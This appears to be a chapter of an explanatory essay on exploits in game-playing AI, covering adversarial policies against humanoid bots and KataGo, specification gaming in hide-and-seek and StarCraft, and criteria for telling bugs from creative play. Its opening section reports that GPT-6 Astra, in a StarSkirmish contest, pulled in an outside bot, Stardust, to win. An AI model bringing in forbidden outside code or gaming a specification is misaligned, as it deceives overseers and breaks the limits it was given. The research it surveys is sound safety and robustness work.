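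### GPT-6 Astra and a borrowed StarCraft bot

StarSkirmish is a contest in which each language model gets an hour to write a C++ bot that plays StarCraft: Brood War. The bots then fight on one of three maps against bots written by other models and some written by people. In early October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was competing against Anthropic's Claude and a human-made bot called Pluto.

Kotzer (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, reported that the GPT-6 Astra bot, after struggling all day, downloaded and brought in Stardust, a bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen made in 2020 and one of the best of its kind. The primary account is a much shorter post on X by the contest's creator, Kai McPheeters, which Kotzer quotes. McPheeters wrote that he was rolling back the model's code so that it was "not contaminated", and that he would let the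 model continue.

The quoted post supports the claims that outside code had got into the entry and that the organizer considered this unacceptable. It does not support the frustration in Kotzer's headline. In *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, Lane (2026) called the borrowing theft of a human's work. The coverage mentions no rule about published code, so it is less clear whether the borrowing also broke a written rule. It is also unclear whether the model fetched Stardust while writing its bot or the bot fetched it later.

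Reports of what happened next are hard to reconcile. According to IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), a Chinese news report, McPheeters announced a few hours later that the repaired bot could beat top entrants. But Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes him asking that Sunday whether GPT-6 Astra could avoid losing 1,000 games to none, and answering two hours later that it could not. Both statements could be true if the opponents were different, but neither report names the opponent in the 1,000 games.

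StarCraft itself seems to have worked normally. The flaw was in the contest's setup, which let an entrant field a program it had not written. The SMAC agents did something very similar when they left their units to the built-in AI, since in both cases a more capable program took over the fighting. But the SMAC agents only had to wander out of bounds and have training reinforce the result, while fetching Stardust requires finding a particular program and recognizing that it would be useful. That is much easier for a model trained on text about StarCraft bots.

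Other contests have a similar format. In LLM Skirmish, for example, models write code that plays one-on-one strategy games against other models' code. Organizers of such contests need to decide which outside programs an entrant may use and enforce that decision in software.

### Software outside the intended game

The four environment exploits involved different kinds of opponents and different parts of the software.

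| Game | Opponents | What the agent made use of |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II battles (SMAC) | Scripted | A rule that returned stray units to the built-in AI |
| Doom in a learned simulator | A network's imitation of scripted monsters | The network's internal state and its prediction errors |
| Cleanup | Fixed programs | Permission to change the live game |
| StarSkirmish | Bots by other models and by people | A program from outside the contest |

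In every row, the agent used something that the designers had not thought of as part of the game. Foerster's team was thinking about how units fight, and the boundary of the control area was an implementation detail. Gallego's software passed the game to the policies so that they could plan their moves, but this accidentally let them change it too. Box surfing is similar, since the force that moves an agent was meant to represent walking. Shield farming is different because recharging shields are a familiar part of StarCraft.

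The opponents in SMAC, the Doom simulator and Cleanup did not adapt, but the agents' side still exploited the environment. In StarSkirmish the other models may have been revising their bots between matches, but nothing in the reports suggests that an opponent's improvement led GPT-6 Astra to Stardust. These exploits required an accessible flaw and a reason to use it, which a scripted opponent that was hard to beat could provide.

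## Exploiting an opponent's weakness versus exploiting the environment

An agent can also win in a bizarre way when the simulated world works exactly as its designers intended. If the opponent is a fixed policy that reacts badly to some unusual situation, the agent can learn to create that situation in every game. An *adversarial policy* is a policy trained to beat one fixed opponent by provoking its mistakes. Unlike an environment exploit, it relies on a flaw in the opponent rather than in the simulation.

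The learning algorithm makes no such distinction. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, describe the attacker's problem in a way that makes this clear. Let $T$ be the game's rule for getting from the current state $s$ and both players' actions to the next state. Once the opponent's policy $\pi_v$ stops changing, the attacker faces a one-player problem with its own rule:

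$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

where $a_\alpha$ is the attacker's action and $a_v$ the opponent's. The opponent is now part of the attacker's environment, like the floor and the walls, and training can find its flaws in the same way.

### The perfect-opponent test

One way to tell the two apart is whether the move would still win against a perfect opponent in the same simulator. Perfect play is meant here in the game-theoretic sense. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) defines solving a game as finding a strategy that guarantees the best possible outcome however the other side plays. Hiders who push both ramps out through the wall seem to leave even perfect seekers with no way into a sealed fort, so the flaw is in the environment. A feint that fools only a badly trained goalkeeper would not beat a perfect one, so it exploits the opponent's weakness.

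Nobody can compute perfect play for most games, but we don't need it to show that a move doesn't beat every opponent. It is enough that an amateur reliably defeats it.

The test can miss flaws in the environment. Box surfing, for example, relies on faulty physics but fails the test because hiders can stop it by locking every box in time. A move can also pass simply because the rules give one side a head start.

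It also helps to change only the environment or only the opponent. A move that stops working once the environment's flaw is fixed depended on the environment, and one that stops working against a different opponent depended on the original opponent. Some moves, including box surfing, depend on both.

### Winning by falling over

Gleave and colleagues changed the opponent but not the physics. They froze the humanoid players that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play, then trained new opponents to beat them. The frozen players, or *victims*, had trained for at least 680 million steps. The new opponents trained for 20 million and got a reward only at the end of each game.

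In the blocking game, the adversarial blocker never stands up. It collapses into a contorted pose, and the runner trying to get past it falls over without being touched.

To test whether the runner was reacting to the blocker's pose, Gleave and colleagues masked its view of the blocker, replacing the position information with fixed values from a typical start of the game.

| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a masked runner |
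|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial policy | 86% | 1% |

Masking makes the runner worse against an ordinary blocker, as expected. Against the adversarial policy, however, the masked runner almost always wins, while the unmasked runner usually loses. The simulator is the same throughout, so the fault must lie in how the runner responds to what it sees.

The attacker's strange behavior alone does not explain its wins, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. The attacker's poses also produced activity in the runner's network unlike any seen with ordinary opponents, which suggests that the attacker had learned poses the network handled especially badly.

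The results were weaker in sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses at once. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. Bansal and colleagues had counted a fall before any contact with the opponent as a tie, whereas Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss. The victims had therefore trained under slightly different rules, which may explain some of the attacker's success in sumo.

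### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Simulated wrestlers are not especially good at wrestling, so perhaps only mediocre policies have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It usually also searches through possible continuations before each move, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

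The attacker started with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first weaker versions and then stronger ones with more search. It learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it could query KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it couldn't see the network's weights.

The attack exploits how KataGo judges whether stones are safe. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attack goes roughly as follows:

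1. The attacker places a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while securing enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.
3. It closes the ring's last escape route before KataGo defends, and then captures the whole ring.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo's estimated win probability was above 90% before move 10. The attacker began building the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. In such games, KataGo's estimate is typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture.

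More search helps KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used 600 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo did not find a saving move in five positions from games it had lost, even with a billion visits.

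These results give a minimum for KataGo's *exploitability*, the most by which any opponent's win rate against it can exceed what perfect play would allow. In a match with equal numbers of games as Black and White, nobody can win more than half the games against a perfect player. A win rate of 97.3% under those conditions would put KataGo's exploitability at 47 percentage points or more.

The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it as both Black and White, and on a public server it ranked at about beginner level. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues treat this circular pattern as the sign of an exploit. Under the perfect-opponent test, the pattern also shows that the attacker exploits a weakness in KataGo rather than a flaw in the board or rules.

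The weakness is also general enough for people to use. After studying the attacker's games, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the cause may be how the network passes information about a group from stone to stone. In a ring of stones, the information would return to its starting point without the network detecting the loop, so the network would count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as much safer than it is.

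### The passing attack and its scoring rule

The team's first attack on KataGo was simpler and more controversial. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. A Go game ends when both players pass in a row. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the scoring program awarded the attacker the win.

This worked because the games were scored under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go. These rules do not give a player an empty area if enemy stones also border it, even if those stones are certain to die. KataGo had not captured the scattered stones, so it got no points for the areas around them. Playing without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted a win by about 135 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by about 86.

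The objection is that no human game would end this way, because human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo would have won easily under that practice. On this view, KataGo passed for the same reason a sensible person would, and the attacker won through a technicality. Some observers suggested that KataGo had learned, or was configured, to play as humans do.

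Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. They had switched off its optional settings for human-style play. The network receives the rules as input, and no other set of rules was more common in its training. The scoring program removed enemy stones from territory that its owner could keep even while passing every turn, so KataGo could have protected its points by playing on until its territory was that secure.

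The perfect-opponent test supports Wang and colleagues' view that the passing attack exploits a weakness in KataGo, because a perfect player under these rules would not pass at that point. Their patch also supports this view. It changes only KataGo, stopping it from passing while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The patched version played about as well as the original and won all 1,000 test games against the attack.

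But as the critics point out, changing only the scoring would also have stopped the passing attack. The attack needs both an odd rule and an opponent that handles it badly, and only 32 visits per move were enough to stop it. It is weak evidence that superhuman programs have deep flaws. The cyclic attack is much stronger evidence, because it captures the stones on the board and leaves no dispute over the score. Wang and colleagues found it by repeating their training against the patched version. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they had added the patch to force a more interesting attack.

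### Attempts at defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker no longer won, even when KataGo used only a modest amount of search. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it learned a variation of the attack that worked.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

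| Defence | Successful attack | Win rate | Visits used by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, to May 2023 | Cyclic | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| The same with new positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, with a small inner group | 42% | 65,536 |
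| Vision transformer | Cyclic, on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 |

The gift attack is the only one here that doesn't involve a ring of stones. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead survives. Like the passing attack, this depends on a particular rule, but the rule is a normal part of Go, and Tseng and colleagues note that the gift would not have helped KataGo even without it.

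The transformer had the same cyclic weakness as the convolutional networks, despite its very different architecture. Because both were trained by the same kind of self-play, Tseng and colleagues consider the training process a likely cause. The result counts against the explanation proposed by KataGo's developer, that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones.

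Each defence made attacks require more compute or work less reliably. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker, and a new one trained from an early starting point won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But KataGo seems to have learned to handle only particular rings, even though the differences between them hardly matter to a human defender.

Gleave and colleagues saw a similar result when they retrained their runner against the contorted blocker. That blocker's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%, but a new attacker then learned to lie on the ground and trip the runner. Because this attack physically obstructs the runner, they take it as a sign that retraining protects against attacks that only confuse the victim.

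### Shin Jin-seo's win in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. Readers of PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, may wonder whether he used one of these weaknesses.

Shin beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap, meaning he placed two stones before KataGo's first move. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, put this advantage at about 18 points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. Morse adds that the organisers had turned down some of the features that make KataGo play more aggressively in handicap games.

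After losing the first game, Shin won the second by 4.5 points. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) called this the first official win over KataGo by a professional. Shin won the third game by 11.5 points, according to *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026). If he started about 18 points ahead, he won because KataGo made up only part of that lead, roughly 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third.

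No account of the match describes a captured ring, a gift of stones or a premature pass. According to 华侨网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin planned to avoid fights and hold on to territory. A cyclic attack, by contrast, requires the attacker to give up most of the board to set the trap.

The closest thing to a known weakness was the opening of the second game. Shin chose the Flying Dagger, a long and intricate sequence in one corner. Wang and colleagues list its variations among the openings that Go programs have handled poorly, but say KataGo's developer had dealt with this by adding many of them to its training. According to Morse, Shin had memorised the right moves, partly by studying KataGo's own play, and the sequence used up a lot of the board. With less of the board open, KataGo had fewer chances to catch up. Shin had prepared well, and there is no sign that KataGo blundered in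 the opening.

The match also shows why the perfect-opponent test has to allow for head starts. 华侨网 put Shin's chance of winning at 99% at the start of the third game. With a lead that large, a perfect Black would presumably beat even a perfect White, with no flaw in the rules or in KataGo. Winning was still an achievement, because strong programs usually beat professionals at this handicap. Morse estimates that FineArt, another leading program, wins about 90% of such games.

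For comparison, Pelrine is not a professional and gave nine stones to a KataGo-based bot. Shin, playing ordinary Go, received two.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

It may seem odd that a program trained on millions of contests could lose to a beginner's strategy. In theory, some idealised forms of self-play converge on a Nash equilibrium, and in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy has no weakness to exploit. Practical self-play aims at something easier. It improves a policy's average result against the opponents it meets, while safety from exploitation depends on its result against the worst opponent there is:

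$$\text{self-play raises } \ \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\,[u(\pi, o)], \qquad \text{robustness requires a high } \ \min_{o}\, u(\pi, o)$$

Here $u(\pi, o)$ is the policy's expected result against opponent $o$, and $D$ is the mix of opponents that training produces. If $D$ contains only copies and recent versions of the same policy, the first quantity can be very good while the second is very poor.

For example, rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo encountered few of them in training. When one did appear, the opponent was a copy using the same network, so it also overrated the ring's safety and was unlikely to attack. The ring usually survived, and the result of the game seemed to confirm the bad estimate. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing a single opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration and leaves training stuck.

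More self-play of the same kind is therefore an inefficient way to find such gaps. KataGo had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Their passing attack took about 20 GPU-days to train, and their cyclic attack took about 2,200. Starting from a random network probably helped, because the attacking networks had not learned which moves strong players avoid.

The obvious remedy is to add opponents trained only to find weaknesses, but this takes a lot of computing. Over the nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing to train attackers as to teach KataGo to resist them. Both Go papers also recommend training with a diverse population, though neither tests this on Go.

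## How designers tell a creative strategy from a bug

Baker and colleagues present box surfing as the fifth of six emergent strategies in their paper's results, but in the discussion they list it first among the ways that agents exploited "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". They call for research into environments without such "unwanted behaviors".

Krakovna and colleagues place inspired solutions and gamed specifications on a single spectrum and say that nobody has an objective way to tell them apart. Designers still have to judge which is which when they choose whether to change the simulator. At least six criteria look plausible, but each gives the wrong answer in some case. Useful cases for testing them include box surfing, a famous move in Go, and a variant of hide-and-seek in which the hiders took the seekers prisoner.

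### Move 37 and the trapped seekers

Move 37 came in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone. Players learn from an early age to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver of DeepMind recalled that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says the idea is now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

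The prisoners come from Baker and colleagues' food protection game. Fifty food pellets are scattered over a central square in a walled arena. Two seekers try to eat the pellets, and three hiders try to stop them with seven elongated boxes. Each pellet eaten gives the seekers 3 points and takes 3 from the hiders, so 150 points are at stake. An episode lasts 200 steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 100, and the hiders cannot move for the last 60, when only the boxes can protect the food.

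The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around as much food as possible. Instead, the hiders went looking for the motionless seekers, pushed them into a corner and walled them in. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, ready to grab a box and close the trap without shutting in its teammates.

A corner already forms two sides of a prison, so the trap takes far less building than the fort. Another variant suggests that the hiders could not have built the fort anyway. In that variant, food kept reappearing at random places in a central square, so the hiders had to enclose the whole square to be sure of protecting the food. They managed this when the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, but when the sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The central square in the food protection game was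 larger still, at two-thirds the size of the arena.

Baker and colleagues describe the trapping as completely surprising and count it as further evidence that self-play can produce complex behaviour. They don't list it among the exploits, although it has a lot in common with them. The rules kept the seekers from moving on their own but didn't stop the hiders from moving them. Children playing hide-and-seek would object if a hider shoved the seeker into a cupboard during the count.

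### Surprise and broken physics

Designers can easily tell whether a strategy surprised them, but surprise is weak evidence that something is wrong. Move 37 surprised nearly everyone. So did the poker program Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017. Noam Brown, who led the work on it, recalls that it would sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of about $100. Strong players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play, and many have since adopted them. Surprise also wears off. Box surfing was no longer unexpected once the researchers had seen it, but the flaw in the environment remained.

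A better candidate test is whether the strategy breaks real physics. Box surfing and moving ramps through walls would count as bugs under this test, but so would fort building. Hiders can lock a box in place without any fastening so that no seeker can move it, and the designers gave them this ability on purpose.

A solution can obey the laws of physics and still be unacceptable. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave, on a physical board of programmable switches. They left out the capacitors that would normally set the rhythm. The process produced a circuit that scored almost perfectly but generated no steady wave. It worked as a radio receiver, using the board's metal tracks as an aerial and amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

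### Written rules and the ethos of a game

Whether a move breaks a rule is a poor test for bugs in a simulator, although it is the natural objection to a dubious move in a human game. The simulator's code determines what can happen, so if the code is also the rulebook, anything an agent does is legal.

Philosophers of sport have argued for decades about how much of a game its written rules contain. They usually start from Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) explains in detail. According to Suits, a game has a goal that people could pursue without it, such as getting a ball into a hole, and rules that forbid the most efficient means, such as dropping the ball in by hand. Players accept these rules just because they make the game possible, which Suits calls the *lusory attitude*. Someone who intends to break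 the rules whenever nobody is looking is not really playing, even if the chance never comes.

By this standard, the hide-and-seek agents were not playing a game, because nothing in their training corresponds to accepting an obstacle for the sake of the contest. Suits divided the people who spoil games into triflers, who recognize the rules but not the goal; cheats, who recognize the goal but not the rules; and spoilsports, who recognize neither (The Marginalian, 2026).

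Even box surfing, the exploit that looks most like cheating, may not count as cheating. *Solving the Puzzle of Cheating in Video Games* (2025) quotes the philosopher A. J. Kreider, who holds that to cheat is to break a covenant with the other players. By that definition, the seekers who surfed on boxes did not cheat, because they had made no covenant.

Suits also separates the rules that make up a game from *rules of skill*, which are advice on how to play it well, such as keeping your eye on the ball. Move 37 broke a rule of skill. An illegal move by AlphaGo would not have counted, and the simulated game was almost identical to the real one, so there were few differences to exploit. The main difference is the treatment of dead stones, which was the subject of the dispute over KataGo's early pass.

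Formalists hold that a game consists only of its written rules. Fred D'Agostino objected in 1981 that every game also has an *ethos*, a set of "unofficial, implicit conventions" about how to apply the rules. When a footballer is hurt, for example, the other players kick the ball out of play, though no written rule requires it. *Formalism Conventionalized* tries to defend Suits's definition of a game by adding an account of how conventions pick out and adapt a game's rules, which concedes much of D'Agostino's point.

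The idea of an ethos explains why walling in the seekers seems unsporting even though no rule forbids it, but it is less useful for deciding how to respond. Critics object that D'Agostino's approach gives no grounds for rejecting a bad convention, since it takes existing practice as the standard. Self-play adds another difficulty because the agents' only customs are those produced by training. The only ethos available is the designers' own, and they may not have worked it out until they see something they dislike.

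### Glitches that people have accepted or banned

Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, have had to settle such questions explicitly. Many of their records depend on triggering programming errors that let them walk through walls or skip most of a game. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, defends this practice by treating a game's code as its physics rather than its rules. If a character can pass through a wall, the code makes that wall passable, whatever the programmer intended. Hemmingsen compares such glitches to the Fosbury Flop, the backward style of high jump that replaced older techniques. Dick Fosbury broke no rule but used the laws of physics in a way no one had expected.

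On this view, box surfing is skilled play. Speedrunners do, however, rule out hacking the game or modifying the hardware. The same rule would allow box surfing but exclude the Cleanup policies that rewrote the live game to give themselves apples.

Some speedrunners prefer to compete without glitches, so they have to define what counts as one. In *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, Ricksand adopts the YouTuber EZScape's distinction between glitches, in which the mechanism itself is unintended, and other tricks, which use an intended mechanism to get an unintended result. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, for instance, a player can jump off a ledge while carrying a bomb so that the explosion throws the character further. Box surfing resembles the bomb jump because moving and grabbing each worked as designed, whereas pushing a ramp through a solid wall is a glitch.

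Ricksand finds that none of the main philosophical theories separates legitimate play from cheating the way speedrunners want. If the code sets the rules, formalism permits every glitch, and even cheat codes, since the programmers put those in. If the players' conventions decide, the same run can be a world record one year and invalid the next. *Ocarina of Time* players have settled the matter by voting and publishing lists of permitted and banned techniques, and they admit that their definition is imperfect.

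Designers can't identify a bug just by asking whether a trick would fail outside the simulator, because a trick that looks like a video-game exploit can also work on a real track. On the last lap of a race at Martinsville in October 2022, Ross Chastain, a driver in the American racing series NASCAR, drove into the outside wall and kept accelerating along it through the final two turns. According to NASCAR's *Ross Chastain clinches Championship 4 berth at buzzer with video-game move* (2022), this took him from tenth place to fifth, won him the last spot in the title race and produced the fastest Cup lap in the track's history. Chastain said he had learned the move from NASCAR 2005 on the Nintendo GameCube, as Sports Illustrated's *NASCAR to penalize wall-riding move inspired by video games in the future* (2023) reports.

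The trick worked in reality, and NBC Sports reports that NASCAR let the result stand. Before the 2023 season, however, NASCAR announced that it would penalize the move under an existing safety rule. The same act became an offence without any change to the rule, so the wording alone did not settle whether it was allowed. According to the Sun Journal, Chastain's rivals had called the move dangerous and contrary to the spirit of fair competition. That danger is absent from a video game, where a player who hits a wall at full speed risks only losing the race.

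Failing outside the simulator doesn't prove that a strategy is a bug, either, since locking boxes would fail there too. The criterion works well when the simulator imitates a particular target, as with the player that learned to stop monsters from firing in a simulated Doom. Its designers wanted it to play the real Doom, where the trick was useless. OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena didn't imitate any particular real place, so there is no obvious target to check box surfing against.

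### Unanswerable moves and lost skills

Moves that no opponent can counter leave the other side with nothing to learn, so a designer who wants an autocurriculum has good reason to worry about them. But some of these moves are good play, such as the hiders' ramp defence in the quadrant environment, which the designers fully expected. Box surfing causes the opposite problem, as it did for the perfect-opponent test, because it depends on a flaw but opponents can still counter it.

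The remaining criterion is whether a move destroys the skill the game is meant to exercise. John Russell, a philosopher of sport, illustrates it with a baseball game from 1887. Louisville's Reddy Mack had already scored when he got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher, allowing a teammate to score too. The rules banned interference only by base runners, and Mack had stopped being one when he crossed home plate. The umpire called the teammate out anyway. Russell agrees with the call because baseball tests running, batting, throwing and catching, and a literal reading of the rules would have turned it into a wrestling match. The league later closed the gap in the rules.

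By this reasoning, the StarCraft units that wandered out of bounds were clearly exploiting a bug, because the benchmark existed to test learned combat and the built-in program was doing the fighting. The food protection game is harder to classify. Trapping the seekers destroyed the skill in question if that skill was building large forts, but if it was using objects as a team, the hiders showed more of it than anyone had asked for. Some philosophers object that the principles behind this approach are too vague to guide real decisions, and here the answer does depend on how broadly one describes the skill.

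The table shows whether each criterion would mark the three test cases as bugs.

| Criterion | Box surfing | Trapping the seekers | Move 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers did not expect it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It breaks real physics | Yes | No | No |
| It breaks a written rule | No | No | No |
| It would fail outside the simulator | Yes | No | No |
| No opponent can answer it | No | Probably | Unknown |
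| It destroys the intended skill | Depends on the aim | Depends on the aim | No |

The last criterion seems the most useful, provided designers decide beforehand how they will use the results. Baker and colleagues wanted to show that competition keeps generating new strategies and counter-strategies, and box surfing is good evidence of that because it forced the hiders to adapt. They also wanted behaviour that was physically grounded and relevant to humans. Box surfing doesn't meet that aim, because the rider moves the box without pushing against anything. Both of their labels for box surfing can therefore be correct. A problem would arise only if someone took the sixth stage of strategy as evidence that the agents had learned six stages' worth of real-world skills.

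### How researchers find exploits

Designers cannot judge a strategy until they notice it, and the usual measures of progress are bad at revealing exploits. Reward can rise because of one, as it did when the StarCraft agents handed over their units. Ratings have the same limitation. The Elo system, devised for chess, gives each player a number $R$ such that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

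An Elo lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. A seeker policy could gain 200 points over its earlier self by getting better at chasing or by finding a hole in the wall, and the rating wouldn't show which. Baker and colleagues note that Elo can't even separate new behaviour from improvements in old behaviour.

Counting what happens to objects is more informative. Most of the six stages are visible in Baker and colleagues' figures for object movement and locking. But the distance objects move doesn't show their direction. In the food protection game, hiders building a fort could look the same as hiders building a prison, because both would move a lot of boxes.

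Designers could look for bugs by measuring things they believe to be impossible. The distance that seekers travel during the preparation phase and the number of ramps outside the walls should both be zero, so any other value would immediately point to a problem. This method works only for assumptions that somebody has thought to test.

Designers can discover exploits they did not anticipate by watching episodes. The programmer Peter Whidden trained an agent on the video game *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for reaching screens it had not seen before. The agent promptly left the first building, then stayed in one part of the starting town. Whidden found that the animated water, flowers and wandering characters there kept producing slightly new screens. He solved the problem by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

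Observers can also be fooled. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand trained on people's comparisons of short video clips of its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to position itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers had to add visual cues to help people judge depth.

The greater difficulty is that there are too many episodes to watch. If a trick occurs in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ randomly chosen episodes is $1 - (1-p)^n$. Designers would have to watch about 300 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a trick that occurs in 1% of them, and about 30,000 for one that occurs in 0.01%. Movement statistics are therefore most useful for choosing which episodes to watch.

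Transfer tests put a trained policy into a different task. Baker and colleagues devised five, including remembering how many boxes went behind a wall, locking boxes in an unknown order, and building a shelter around a cylinder. On three of the five, agents pretrained on hide-and-seek learned faster and finished with higher rewards than two comparison groups. In the construction tasks, policies from the first stage of hide-and-seek, before any tool use, did about as well as policies from later stages.

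These tests were designed to measure skills and would have been poor at catching exploits. They used the same actions and types of object as the original game, so an agent could presumably have surfed on boxes in them too. A transfer test exposes an exploit only if the new setting lacks the flaw. To check for box surfing, designers could keep the same arena but prevent agents from pushing themselves along while off the floor. If the seekers' success rate then fell sharply, they had been relying on the flaw.

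### Fixing the world, penalizing the act or leaving it alone

Once designers have decided that a behaviour is unwanted, the most reliable remedy is to make it impossible, but the fix can also rule out other behaviours that work. Simulations of walking robots commonly end an episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that they removed this cutoff while searching for as many different gaits as possible. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet barely touching the ground. Designers should therefore keep the cutoff if they want a robot to walk upright, but remove it if they want to know what the body can do.

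A penalty is less reliable, as the food protection game shows. To keep hiders near the food, the standard version took a point from any that came too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. Baker and colleagues also tried one version without this penalty and another with it in force throughout the game.

| Penalty for approaching the wall | Training samples before trapping emerged | How the hiders did it |
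|---|---|---|
| None | About 35 billion | One hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers |
| After preparation only | About 70 billion | All the hiders got out before the penalty began |
| Throughout | About 140 billion | Hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

Each extension of the penalty doubled the training needed to learn the trick, but no version prevented it. The penalty applied to a place, and when it was in force throughout, the hiders learned to do the same thing from somewhere else, using a box as a pole so that only the seekers ended up in the corner.

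This is only a rough guide to how well penalties work, because the researchers were not trying to stop the trapping, and they give a single figure for each setting. As with box surfing, stopping training early would have been misleading, because the penalty in force throughout would have seemed to work after 100 billion samples. A penalty for moving a seeker during preparation would have targeted the trapping more directly. Fixing the seekers to the floor would have been more reliable still, although the hiders could then have tried to wall them in.

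It is reasonable to leave an exploit in place when the experiment is about adaptation and nobody intends to use the policies elsewhere. Researchers could report results with the exploit available and with it removed, as speedrunners keep separate records for runs with and without glitches.

Leaving an exploit in the environment can also distort what the opposing team learns. Locking every box made sense for hiders when seekers could ride the boxes, but it would waste time against seekers limited to ordinary mechanics.

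## AlphaStar: action caps and a camera view as rules of fair play

A simulated world can be free of bugs and still give an agent an unfair advantage over a person. StarCraft II, for instance, has no rule about how many orders a player may give per second, and its makers didn't need one because human hands and eyes already set a limit. When DeepMind built AlphaStar, a program that plays the full game, it had to write similar limits into the software. Players criticized the first set of limits after a public demonstration in January 2019, and DeepMind tightened them before testing AlphaStar on a public server later that year.

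### A game built for human hands

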